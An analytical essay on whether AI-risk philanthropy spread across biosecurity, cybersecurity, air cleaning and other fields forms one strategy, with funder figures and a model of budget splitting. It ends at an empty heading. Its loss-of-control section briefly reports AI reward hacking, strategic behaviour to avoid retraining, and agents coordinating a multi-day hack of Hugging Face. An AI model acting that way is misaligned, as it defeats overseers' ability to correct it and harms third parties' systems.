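# Whether Funding Across Many Domains Is a Coherent Strategy for Reducing AI Risk

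## What would make grants in many fields a single strategy?

Funding for AI safety is money that foundations, governments and private donors give to reduce the harm that advanced artificial intelligence might do. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker co-founded by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, began working on the subject in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. At first it mostly supported academic research, new policy institutes and the training of specialists. Money given in the name of AI risk still pays for alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the ends their designers intend), but it now also pays for biosecurity, cybersecurity, labour policy, work on children's use of AI, and the upkeep of public institutions. A foundation that supports all of these may have one plan with many parts, or it may have a list of good causes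 labelled "AI". To tell which, we first need some idea of the harms at issue, and then a test that distinguishes a plan from a list.

### The routes to serious harm

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen name three pathways that worry Coefficient Giving: extreme misuse, loss of control over advanced AI agents, and rapid change that strains institutions and leads to global security threats. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier Open Philanthropy page, used nearly the same division: misuse, accidents and drastic societal change.

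Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. Someone who wants to release a deadly virus may lack the skill to make one, and an AI system that can plan experiments and explain why they failed supplies some of that skill. Berger and Oehlsen also count authoritarian control as misuse, since a regime could use AI for surveillance and personalised propaganda. Closer monitoring of the public might stop a terrorist, but a would-be autocrat wants it too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* likewise argues that many misuse risks need remedies that seem to contradict one another.

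Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems pursue ends their operators did not intend and nobody can correct them any longer. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks right, so the system may learn something other than what they wanted. If people also hand it important decisions faster than they can check them, the error becomes hard to undo. Current systems already show small versions of the problem, such as reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task the score stands for) and strategic behaviour to avoid retraining. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident fell far short of a permanent loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben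 and colleagues, 2025) describes growing attention to the subject from policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* attributes gradual damage to institutions to competition, which can cause it without anyone intending harm or any AI rebelling. Machines become the better choice for most jobs, then for most decisions, and eventually even for art and companionship. Governments and firms that once depended on people's work have less and less reason to serve them. This may take only a few years, and the problem would remain even if researchers had solved alignment and prevented the worst misuse.

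This slow erosion is different from the third item on Coefficient Giving's list. Berger and Oehlsen mean military and information systems that change too quickly for governments to react, so that a crisis escalates by accident. A hotline between two general staffs would help with that, but not with workers' loss of bargaining power. Other lists differ in what they add to misuse and loss of control. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) also has a separate heading for concentration of power. Of the earlier taxonomies that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews, one lists societal harms beside misuse and loss of control, and another lists misalignment,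 single points of failure and overreliance. These sources agree fairly well on misuse and loss of control, but much less on what else to include. A funder who supports institutions in the name of AI risk therefore has to explain the mechanism more fully than one who funds work on misuse or loss of control.

### Three kinds of spread

Arguments about broad funding go wrong when the two sides have different kinds of breadth in mind.

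A funder can spread money between causes that it values for different reasons. Coefficient Giving is expanding its grants for global health and farm animal welfare in the same year as its grants for AI safety. It funds animal welfare because it thinks animal suffering matters in itself, not because better conditions for hens would make a rogue AI less likely. Even a programme with "AI" in its title may not aim to reduce AI risk. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving call for work on how global health priorities should change in a world transformed by AI, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. That may be an excellent use of money, but its aim is health and prosperity in those countries, and a project could succeed completely without changing the odds of an AI catastrophe.

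A funder can also divide money among efforts to address different routes to an AI catastrophe, for example by paying one group to study deceptive behaviour in AI models and another to keep bomb-makers from using the models. Both grants aim to prevent the same outcome. Whether the division makes sense depends on how large each danger is, how much a grant can reduce it, and whether the remedies interfere with each other.

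A funder can also spread grants across successive defences against a single route to disaster. For an engineered pandemic, these might include a filter that stops an AI model from answering dangerous questions, checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, a stock of respirators and a means of cleaning indoor air. All four protect against the same attack, though they seem to belong to separate fields with different experts. The case for funding several of them depends on how likely they are to fail together, which is an engineering question and has little to do with moral values.

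A grant's field does not determine which route to AI risk it addresses. When Coefficient Giving invited biosecurity proposals in 2026, it gave two AI-related reasons: AI could help bad actors build biological weapons, and capable AI systems might themselves use biotechnology in harmful ways. One grant can therefore address both misuse and loss of control, so a budget spread across many fields may be more unified than it looks. Two grants with "AI safety" in their titles, on the other hand, can turn out to have nothing in common.

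### Following one grant from money to risk

A theory of change is the chain of causes by which a grant is supposed to produce the result the funder wants. Neglectedness is how little money and labour a problem receives from everyone else. In a conversation reproduced in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna says that she and her colleagues look for causes that are important, neglected and tractable. She warns that neglectedness alone is a poor guide, because a problem can lack funders when it is hard to make progress on. Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar, as opposed to the average dollar already spent. For example, if 30 million workers must leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running during a pandemic, respirators for them may save a country, but the next million respirators would go to people who could have stayed indoors, so the next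 respirator is worth much less than the average one.

Clean indoor air is a useful example because it seems so remote from AI. The argument for funding it is that AI may help someone engineer a pathogen, the worst pathogens would spread through the air, and people catch airborne diseases mostly indoors. In *The Four Pillars*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who directs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity work, argues that physical barriers work even against threats nobody has foreseen. He reasons that a clever attacker can design around any particular vaccine or drug, but every pathogen must physically enter the body, and the lungs are the weakest point of entry.

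Open Philanthropy, for example, recommended a grant of $3.2 million over three years to Columbia University for research led by David Brenner on far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light that kills microbes and appears to stop at the outer layer of human skin. The grant funds tests on various viruses and fungi and, more ambitiously, direct measurements of whether the light reduces the spread of disease. The case for it already assumes that nobody else would have paid for the same work and that the team can measure transmission, which is far harder than counting dead microbes on a dish.

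Research protects people only if the lamps are installed, so the next step depends on the assumption that missing evidence, rather than price or regulation, is holding back adoption. In a 2023 report, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities estimated that upgrading every commercial building in the United States for cleaner air would cost roughly $214 billion, some 67,000 times the Columbia grant. They later replaced that version and described it as misleading or mathematically underspecified in several places, so the figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. Even so, the grant can work only by influencing how others spend a much larger budget.

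One manufacturer showed in a test chamber that its filter removed more than 99% of virus particles from a room-sized space in 20 minutes. Expecting similar results once the equipment is installed assumes that occupied rooms behave like test chambers and that people leave the machines on.

Two trials in long-term care have not clearly shown that cleaning the air reduces infections. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, randomised 95 English care homes, of which 91 completed the study, either to receive portable filters in communal rooms and some bedrooms or to carry on as usual. Staff kept the filters running on about 97% of days. Residents averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter with filters and 1.04 without. The adjusted ratio was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.33), which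 is consistent with a useful reduction of a quarter or with no effect. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested ultraviolet appliances in the shared areas of four Australian care facilities and found a similar ratio of 0.91 on their main measure (interval 0.77 to 1.09). A time-series analysis that the team added after extending the study showed 12.2% fewer infections a week, but an analysis chosen late deserves less weight than the planned one.

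These results suggest that ordinary air cleaners won't noticeably reduce routine winter infections among frail people whom carers wash and feed at close range. They are weaker evidence about air cleaning in an emergency. The bedroom filters in the English trial delivered 60 cubic metres of clean air an hour, or about two air changes in a 30-cubic-metre room. *The Four Pillars* sets a target of "3-5 logs" of protection, a thousandfold to hundred-thousandfold reduction, in buildings that ordinary people could retrofit within two weeks. No care-home trial has tested anything like that. Coefficient Giving's 2026 *Request for Proposals* reflects the same distinction. Its core priorities include air disinfectants that people could stockpile or make quickly, but it lists far-UVC for continuous use in occupied rooms, the most obvious application of the Columbia research, among the things Coefficient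 Giving is much less likely to fund.

The last step is from fewer infections to a smaller chance of catastrophe. It assumes that the pathogen is airborne, that someone detects it in time, that people act on the warning, and that other defences exist. For mirror bacteria (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, against which immune systems might be helpless), *The Four Pillars* concedes that clean rooms do little good unless many people also have respirators, because somebody has to go out for food and repair the power lines. When 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, interviewed Snyder-Beattie, the host said that Snyder-Beattie's team thought the plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. That claim covers the whole set of defences, not just air cleaning.

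A chain like this works only if every step holds. If each of five steps had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 17% of the time. The numbers are invented, and a long shot can still be worth $3.2 million when the stakes are this high. But a funder should write the steps down, because several likely steps can combine into an unlikely result. When the grant appears in an AI budget, its benefit also has to be discounted. Clean air protects people from a pathogen whatever its source, including nature and careless scientists, so only the benefit that corresponds to the biological danger AI adds counts as a reduction in AI risk.

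### A working test of coherence

The test proposed here has four conditions. No funder or academic authority stands behind it. Grants in many fields form a single strategy for reducing AI risk if:

1. all of them serve one common outcome, which the funder has stated;
2. each of them has a causal path to that outcome;
3. the funder has a rule for placing the next dollar;
4. the funder can say what finding would move money from one field to another.

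The outcome has to be narrow enough to exclude some grants. Almost any grant serves "a good future with AI", while "a lower chance that AI causes a global catastrophe" excludes many. Coefficient Giving says it wants to solve the most important and neglected problems in the transition to transformative AI and in reducing biological risk. Read strictly, those are two outcomes. A funder can merge them into a wider one, such as fewer global catastrophes of any origin, but it must then be ready to compare alignment research with defences against natural pandemics.

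The air-cleaning example supplies the causal path. That path may be long and doubtful, as long as the funder has stated the assumptions behind it and someone could find out whether they are false.

The rule for the next dollar can be simple. A funder might always send it to the field where marginal value is highest, or it might give each field a fixed share for a reason that follows from the outcome it wants. The 2026 biosecurity call sorts proposals into core and secondary priorities, which is a rough rule within one field. A funder working across fields also has to choose between, for example, a respirator and a month of an alignment researcher's time, and that sorting doesn't help it choose.

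The fourth condition is the easiest for funders to skip, because stating good intentions can look like meeting it. Berger and Oehlsen say that they test different theories of change and adapt to what they learn. That is the right attitude, but an outsider can check it only if the funder says in advance which findings would change its grants. A French trial could produce one such finding. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* is the protocol for a study of 848 ultraviolet units in 12 nursing homes over two winters, the second ending in April 2026. Every unit is switched on, but some contain a hidden filter that blocks the ultraviolet light, so staff and residents cannot tell which are working. Neither of the earlier trials had that safeguard. A funder who pays for permanent ultraviolet lighting in care homes could announce beforehand that it would move the money elsewhere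 after a clear null result. A funder who stockpiles emergency disinfectants would have to name some other finding, perhaps that volunteers tried to retrofit a building and failed. Coefficient Giving already expects this of its grantees. Its biosecurity call seeks evaluations of AI models "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action if they trigger".

A portfolio can fail the test and still be worthwhile. A foundation that funds malaria nets, campaigns for hen welfare and alignment research doesn't need a common outcome, provided that each programme does enough good by its own standard. But it cannot justify a weak grant as part of a larger plan against AI risk. Early funders of a new field are in a harder position. Open Philanthropy for years supported people who disagreed about what the dangers were and how to reduce them, and in 2020 its programme director Luke Muehlhauser was openly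 unsure whether tighter regulation would lower or raise the risk. A funder that uncertain cannot reliably predict how a grant will affect the outcome. Funding competing ideas may still be the best option, since it produces knowledge that a later strategy will need. It becomes part of a strategy once the funder can say which disagreement the grants are meant to settle and what it would do differently afterwards.

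## How is the money divided?

Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In September 2026 it put its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) at $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants came to $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by that point in 2026.

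Together the two portfolios were worth $198 million in 2024 and $416 million in 2025. Biosecurity's share barely changed, from 15.2% to 15.6%, even though the total more than doubled. The ratio may be deliberate, or the two teams may have happened to grow at the same rate, and two years of data are too few to determine which.

The 2026 figures don't yet give a reliable share for biosecurity, because the $1 billion is a forecast for twelve months, the $150 million is a count up to September, and both are minimums. As they stand, biosecurity gets about 13% of the combined total. If the $150 million covered eight months and the pace held, the full year would bring $225 million and the share would be about 18%. But the pace may not hold, because large grants are spread unevenly over the year. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio, slightly more than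 in all of 2025. A commitment can also cover several years, as with a three-year, $68 million renewal for the research organisation Epoch AI, so the total committed in a year may differ from what grantees spend that year.

Coefficient Giving did not foresee the 2026 jump in its AI giving. In March, Alexander Berger warned in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams might focus on creating new organisations that could absorb more money later. Six months later, Coefficient Giving expected to nearly triple its AI giving.

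A coherent strategy needs a rule for deciding where the next dollar goes. Berger says Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalise marginal returns, moving money between funds until another dollar would do as much good in one as in another. He says it does this within cause areas and "sometimes" across them. Now that nearly every fund has a bigger budget, he also wants staff to focus less on such trade-offs and more on ambitious projects that would not exist unless somebody started them. The rule is therefore weakest between cause areas such as AI and biosecurity, where a funder with a mixed portfolio most needs it.

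Berger says the organisation takes a "diversified approach" to AI and has no single theory of change for making AI go well. It could still have a single strategy, but the 15% reflects what two teams found worth funding, so citing it as an expert estimate of how large the biological danger is would be a mistake.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The other very large portfolio belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to two programmes, Life Sciences and Curing Diseases, and AI Resilience. AI resilience is society's ability to withstand harms from AI, but the Foundation also uses the term for research on the AI systems themselves. It has not said how much each programme will receive, and WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) noted that the pledge came without a time frame. The whole $25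 billion should not be counted as AI safety funding, because a good part of it will go to work on diseases such as Alzheimer's.

In March 2026, board chair Bret Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in four programmes: life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and support for communities. Some of this money also counts towards the $25 billion, so adding the two pledges together would double-count it.

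In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba describes the resilience programme he leads. He recalls that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem. He still considers alignment critical but now calls it "only one part of the puzzle". He compares AI to electricity. After Edison's power station lit up Manhattan in 1882, people died from shocks and fires, and some cities debated whether to give up the technology. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and a national code gradually made it safe. Zaremba expects AI to need a similar accumulation of safeguards, built in years instead of decades.

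The electrical safety analogy gives a fair reason to think that improving the device alone is not enough. A well-insulated lamp doesn't help much in a badly wired house, and an AI system that faithfully does what its user wants is still dangerous if the user wants to make a pathogen. The analogy is less useful for deciding how to divide a budget, because electrical safety had no central funder choosing between breakers and building codes, and the people who wrote the codes could study fires that had already happened.

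Zaremba gives more specific reasons for the four areas he has chosen:

- In biosecurity he favours defences that work against any pathogen, because AI could help people create many different ones. The money is to cover prevention, detection and defence, including protective equipment and indoor air cleaning.
- In cybersecurity he wants to help important organisations that can't afford to protect themselves, since large companies can pay for their own defences.
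- In model safety he notes that AI companies already spend heavily, and proposes to fund independent evaluators, public infrastructure for checking deployed systems, and alignment science.
- For young people he wants independent research on how AI affects learning, development and human connection, as a basis for safety standards and for decisions by schools and families.

The case for funding cybersecurity and model safety is that they are neglected. In the case for funding work on young people, Zaremba instead describes a gap in the evidence about a present concern, and he doesn't link it to a global catastrophe. He doesn't need to, because the Foundation's stated mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, is broad enough to cover almost any useful grant connected with AI.

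The resilience programme's areas have also changed since March, when Taylor named three initial ones: children and youth, biosecurity, and model safety. The Foundation added cybersecurity later in the year. Zaremba explains why cybersecurity matters, but not what the Foundation had learned since March that justified adding it, or whether its funding came out of the other three areas. Jobs belong to the resilience agenda in principle, but they have their own programme because the Foundation expects such large economic change. The "AI resilience" category in the Foundation's accounts therefore includes children's use of AI but not unemployment.

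When Zaremba wrote, the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. He gave no breakdown across the four areas. In early November 2026, the ten latest items on the Foundation's news page did not include a list of resilience grantees. They covered topics such as city services, voice technology, health data and weather-style forecasting for small farmers.

One recipient, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, announced in *Building a three day early warning* that the Foundation had granted it $17.2 million to detect new pathogens. SecureBio sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without choosing in advance which germs to look for, so it might notice an unknown engineered virus. It now needs about fourteen days to get from a sample to a usable result and intends to cut that to three within a year. It will also extend its swab programme to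 three more cities and pay outside consultants to look for ways an attacker could evade detection. If the grant is part of the batch Zaremba described, it accounts for about 13% of the money in that batch.

Other Foundation money is easier to trace and has less to do with risk. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), published on 1 October, names 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. that would share $50 million, or about $307,000 each on average. They provide local services, run arts organisations or publish local news. The fund has "AI" in its name and is meant to let them explore what AI could do for their work, but the grants are unrestricted and recipients don't have to use AI at all.

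The Foundation gives away little relative to its wealth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on a tax filing for 2025. At the end of that year, the Foundation held OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's assets. It gave about $41 million to over 200 organisations that year, or roughly 0.025% of that sum. WTOP News reported that it granted $7.6 million in 2024. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* notes that much of the fortune is a stake in a company and cannot be handed out like cash. It also quotes Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, calling the first grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money".

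Giving has since sped up a lot. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of it. That would meet Taylor's target early, at least in approved grants. The resilience grants, the community fund and the first $100 million for life sciences, which Zaremba dates to April, add up to about $280 million. Those three announcements leave most of the $1 billion unexplained and do not show what share of it serves AI safety.

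OpenAI the company also gives money, and headlines can easily confuse its giving with the Foundation's. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company pledged AI tools, training and technical help to operators of essential services, first in the United States and later elsewhere. This pledge is separate from Taylor's billion and is partly in kind, and a firm that gives away its own product can value the gift at far more than it costs to provide. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the company promised $2 million in November for research on AI and children. Children's safety was already one of the Foundation's four resilience areas.

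### Other foundations and governments

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and recommends grants for them to fund. One of its staff put the money it directed in 2025 at over $60 million, more than double the 2024 figure. The running total on its website then rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. If it rises by as much again in the second half of the year, the increase for 2026 will be about $350 million. The money belongs to Longview's donors, who may also report it, so a total for the field could count it twice.

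In October 2025 Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, announced $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Except possibly for security, these are areas of life that AI will affect, not ways it could cause a catastrophe, and the coalition does not present the work as a plan to prevent one. The $500 million therefore doesn't belong in a total of funding for reducing catastrophic AI risk.

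Among public funders, the UK AI Security Institute runs one of the larger schemes devoted to alignment. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the total for the institute's Alignment Project at more than £27 million ($34 million), with typical grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Although a government body runs the scheme, about 22% of the money comes from OpenAI, whose models the research may concern. OpenAI says its contribution will not influence the selection of projects, which stays with the institute's existing process.

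The Alignment Project also shows how a narrow aim can produce a broad list of grantees. It funds economists, cognitive scientists, cryptographers, and specialists in game theory and computational complexity. They are all working on one problem, though the grants would look diffuse if sorted by university department. The institute spreads its money among them because nobody knows which discipline will produce the useful idea. ARIA, a separate British agency for high-risk research, has backed an unusual approach to the same problem with its Safeguarded AI programme, which seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave.

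Governments as a whole spread their money much more widely, for reasons that may have nothing to do with their views on AI risk. A legislature votes money to a department for a purpose, and officials can't move it to another department whose problem they think matters more. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is not responsible for hospitals or unemployment benefits. In the United States, the National Science Foundation funds basic research, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps protect power grids and water systems. The European Union's research programmes must serve many member states and sciences. Each body may spend its own share well even if no one has compared that share with the others.

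Public bodies also have obligations to everyone they tax. A private foundation can decide that a small chance of catastrophe outweighs every present harm, but voters expect a government to help people with present concerns too, such as parents worried about chatbots and clerks who have lost their jobs. A government may therefore be right to fund ten fields. A private foundation doesn't have these obligations, so they aren't a reason for it to spread its grants the same way.

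The figures below come from different kinds of record, and several of them overlap, so the columns should not be summed.

| Funder and programme | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168M | $351M | over $1B | Commitments; 2026 is a full-year forecast |
| Coefficient Giving: technical AI safety team alone | $46M | $157M | not given | Overlaps with the row above |
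| Coefficient Giving: biosecurity | $30M | $65M | over $150M | Grants; 2026 runs only to September |
| OpenAI Foundation: all programmes | $7.6M | about $41M | $1B | Grants made in 2024 and 2025; approvals over eight months of 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation: AI resilience | none announced | none announced | over $130M | Grants near completion when Zaremba wrote; included in the row above if since approved |
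| Longview Philanthropy | under half of 2025 | over $60M | $177M by June | Money directed on behalf of donors; 2026 is the rise in a running total |
| Humanity AI | none | $500M pledged | same pledge | Five years, several foundations |
| UK AI Security Institute: Alignment Project | none | scheme opened | over £27M | Total fund, including private money |

### How labels change the shares

The second row of the table comes from Berger's letter, where he reports that the technical AI safety team more than tripled its giving, from $46 million to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. The figures of $168 million and $351 million for the same years are much larger because they also include security and fieldbuilding. Both sets are accurate, and either could appear in an article as what Coefficient Giving "spends on AI safety".

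Biosecurity's share of the money depends on what it is compared with. Its share of combined funding for biosecurity and the wider AI portfolio barely changed, from about 15% in 2024 to 16% in 2025. If the comparison is with technical AI safety alone, its share fell from 39% to 29%. Biosecurity also received less than 7% of everything Coefficient Giving gave in 2025, a total that Berger puts at over $1 billion and that includes malaria, housing and farm animals. Anyone who claims that a funder favours or neglects a field should say which comparison they are using.

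The label "biosecurity" also covers a wide range of work. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, a list of grants from before the organisation changed its name, includes $2.3 million to the drug company Exscientia for work on an antiviral approach, $570,000 for SecureBio's early-warning project, $286,000 for a policy fellowship at the University of Maryland and $30,000 for research on food production. These may all be good grants, but the list does not show how much of each one's benefit concerns AI.

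Sorting by recipient would not fix the problem. SecureBio has one division that looks for pathogens and another that tests AI models for biological dangers, including models made by OpenAI. SecureBio says that the two divisions have separate leaders and budgets, and that the Foundation's grant can pay only for pathogen detection and doesn't limit what any part of the organisation may publish. Counting SecureBio as either a biosecurity group or an AI safety group would misclassify one of its divisions.

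This ambiguity underlies a dispute about whether funders neglect AI catastrophes other than loss of control. In an online exchange from the Open Philanthropy years, a group of writers argued that they do, citing engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons as leading examples. They had searched Open Philanthropy's grant database and found nothing on AI-related biological risk. A critic replied that the organisation's biosecurity programme already gave considerable attention to AI. The relevant money went to groups and individuals working on biological risk in general, and some of Open Philanthropy's own staff worked on the subject directly, which would not appear in a list of grants.

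The critic said that a pandemic made with the help of AI would call for much the same response as any other: early detection, quarantine, contact tracing and fast vaccine production. He said everyone already agreed that AI should stay away from nuclear weapons, and he saw little to add except that politicians should understand how poorly anyone understands AI systems. He also thought the writers had overlooked cyberattacks. They admitted this, and said they should have interviewed some researchers instead of relying so much on published literature. They disagreed with him about biology, where they thought AI might produce highly novel strains and speed up their development.

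The writers were probably right about the labels but too quick to infer a shortage of money from them. A search for grants that mention both AI and biology will miss a wastewater programme that would catch an AI-designed virus. But the critic's reply counts general preparedness in full, when only part of its benefit concerns AI. If, for illustration, AI accounts for half of the danger that Coefficient Giving's 2025 biosecurity grants protect against, then only $32.5 million of the $65 million belongs in the comparison, and biosecurity's share of the combined budget drops from 16% to about 8%. The larger AI portfolio should be discounted in the same way, because not all of it is aimed at loss of control. "Security" can include keeping criminals from stealing a model, and people who complete a training programme may go on to study either problem.

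A gap in one funder's budget does not show that society as a whole neglects the problem. Health ministries run disease surveillance and buy vaccines, but tables of AI safety grants don't include that spending. In cybersecurity, counting a single additional pledge could reverse the conclusion that the field is neglected. OpenAI's pledge of tools and training, taken at face value, is about as large as everything Coefficient Giving expected to commit to its AI portfolio in 2026.

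## When does splitting a budget beat concentrating it?

The standard argument against splitting a charitable budget comes from the economist Steven Landsburg. In *Giving your all* (1997), a *Slate* column, he argued that donors who care only about the people they help should give everything to the best charity they can find. Suppose you plan to give $100 to CARE, which fights poverty, and then $100 to the American Cancer Society. Before you start, you learn that a stranger is about to give $100 to CARE. You would probably still give your first $100 to CARE, because the stranger's gift hardly changes how much good the next $100 can do there. Your own first gift hardly changes that either, so your second $100 should also go to CARE.

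The mathematics is short. Let U(x, y) be the good done when two charities have x and y dollars. A donor adds a dollars to one and b dollars to the other, and a + b cannot exceed the donor's budget. If the gift is small, the extra good is approximately

U_x · a + U_y · b

where U_x and U_y are the good that one more dollar does at each charity. This sum is largest when the whole budget goes to the charity with the higher rate. *The one charity theorem* extends the proof to any number of charities and adds that uncertainty doesn't change the result. A donor who is unsure how good each charity is can average over the possibilities, and one average will almost certainly come out highest.

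Investors spread their money because each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Losing your home would hurt more than gaining a second one would please you, so it makes sense to accept a lower average return in exchange for safety. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2013) explains that this reasoning doesn't carry over to charity, because sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor doesn't feel ten times as pleased. A donor who splits is more likely to have personally done at least some good, but the beneficiaries get less help on average.

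The case for concentrating a budget assumes that the gift is small compared with the field, whatever its share of the donor's income. A post on Econlib (2008) notes that only someone both extremely wealthy and extremely generous could turn the world's most important cause into the second most important. In *On giving to charity*, a reply to Landsburg, Felix Salmon disputed a different assumption, that the total a person gives is fixed. If someone supports a cancer charity with money they would otherwise have spent on a holiday, CARE loses nothing. Foundations have some of this freedom too, since they can give more this year or keep the money for later. But once a foundation has set a budget for reducing AI risk, any money it gives to one field is unavailable to the others.

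### Budgets large enough to split

A large funder runs into diminishing returns. An organisation usually hires its best people and starts its best projects first, so later dollars achieve less. A donor with a lot of money also has to rely on staff or advisers who know each grantee less well. Tomasik guesses that $1 billion would be only about 300 to 500 times as valuable as $1 million. If returns diminish at a steady rate, each tenfold increase in money does roughly seven or eight times as much good.

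Suppose a funder supports two fields in which each dollar does less good than the one before. If the next dollar would prevent more harm in cybersecurity than the last dollar prevents in alignment research, the funder should move that last dollar to cybersecurity. It should keep moving money until the last dollar does equal good in every field that receives any. Under this rule of equal marginal value, a field gets nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar elsewhere. A donor whose money would run out before returns in the best field fell to those in the next best should therefore give everything to the best field, as Landsburg advises.

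To see how the rule works, take two separate dangers with invented numbers. One has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other a 2% chance. After a funder spends x million dollars on either risk, a fraction exp(−x/500) of it remains, which is about 82% after $100 million and 37% after $500 million. Treat the risks as additive, so that the total in percentage points is

R = 8 exp(−x₁/500) + 2 exp(−x₂/500)

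where x₁ is the money spent on the larger risk and x₂ the money spent on the smaller one. (Barriers on a single route to disaster are different, because their failure probabilities multiply.)

The first million spent on the larger risk removes 0.016 points (8/500), compared with 0.004 points (2/500) for the first million spent on the smaller one. A donor with $100 million should spend all of it on the larger risk, because even the last million removes 0.013 points there.

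The two marginal values become equal when the larger risk has shrunk from 8 points to 2, which takes $500 million × ln 4, or about $693 million. After that, another dollar reduces either risk by the same amount, so the funder should divide the rest evenly. With a budget of $1 billion, it puts about $847 million into the larger risk and $153 million into the smaller one, which leaves 2.94 points of risk. Spending everything on the larger risk would leave 3.08 points, and an even split would leave 3.68.

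The best split removes only 0.14 points more risk than concentration, which removes 6.92. An even split removes 0.60 points less than concentration. A funder that knows it should diversify, but not in what proportions, can therefore easily remove less risk by dividing its budget equally than by concentrating it. The smaller risk's 15% share resembles biosecurity's share at Coefficient Giving only by coincidence, and other inputs would give a different share.

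Now suppose the smaller risk falls faster with funding, so that exp(−x/100) of it remains after x million dollars. The first million spent on it removes 2/100, or 0.02 points, more than it would remove from the larger risk. The funder should therefore put the first $22 million (100 × ln 1.25) into the smaller risk, and after that five of every six dollars into the larger one. The table gives the points of risk that remain under each policy.

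| Budget | Scale for the smaller risk | All to the larger risk | Even split | Best split (larger / smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100M | 500 | 8.55 | 9.05 | 8.55 ($100M / $0) |
| $1B | 500 | 3.08 | 3.68 | 2.94 ($847M / $153M) |
| $100M | 100 | 8.55 | 8.45 | 8.43 ($65M / $35M) |
| $1B | 100 | 3.08 | 2.96 | 1.88 ($815M / $185M) |

With the faster response, the best split of $1 billion gains 1.20 points over concentration, more than eight times as much as before. The existence of several dangers is therefore a weak argument for breadth on its own, but the argument is much stronger when a funder can point to a smaller danger that is cheap to reduce.

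Research on computer security offers some support for steeply falling returns. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result that, under broad assumptions, an organisation should never spend more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it, because the last weaknesses cost the most to remove. The exponential curve has the same ceiling. If the expected loss is E dollars and spending x reduces it to E exp(−x/s), the sum of the remaining loss and the spending is smallest at x = s ln(E/s), which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of E. The ceiling hardly constrains philanthropists, since 37% of the expected loss from a global catastrophe is more than any of them has. But a funder that tries to eliminate one danger completely will still get little from its last dollars.

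How quickly returns fall also depends on how broadly the funder defines a field. If "biosecurity" counts as one field, staff can move money from respirators to wastewater testing when respirators become less cost-effective, so returns fall more slowly for the whole field than for respirators alone. A foundation that funds only one field can therefore still be following the equal-marginal-value rule within it.

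### Starting where other funders stop

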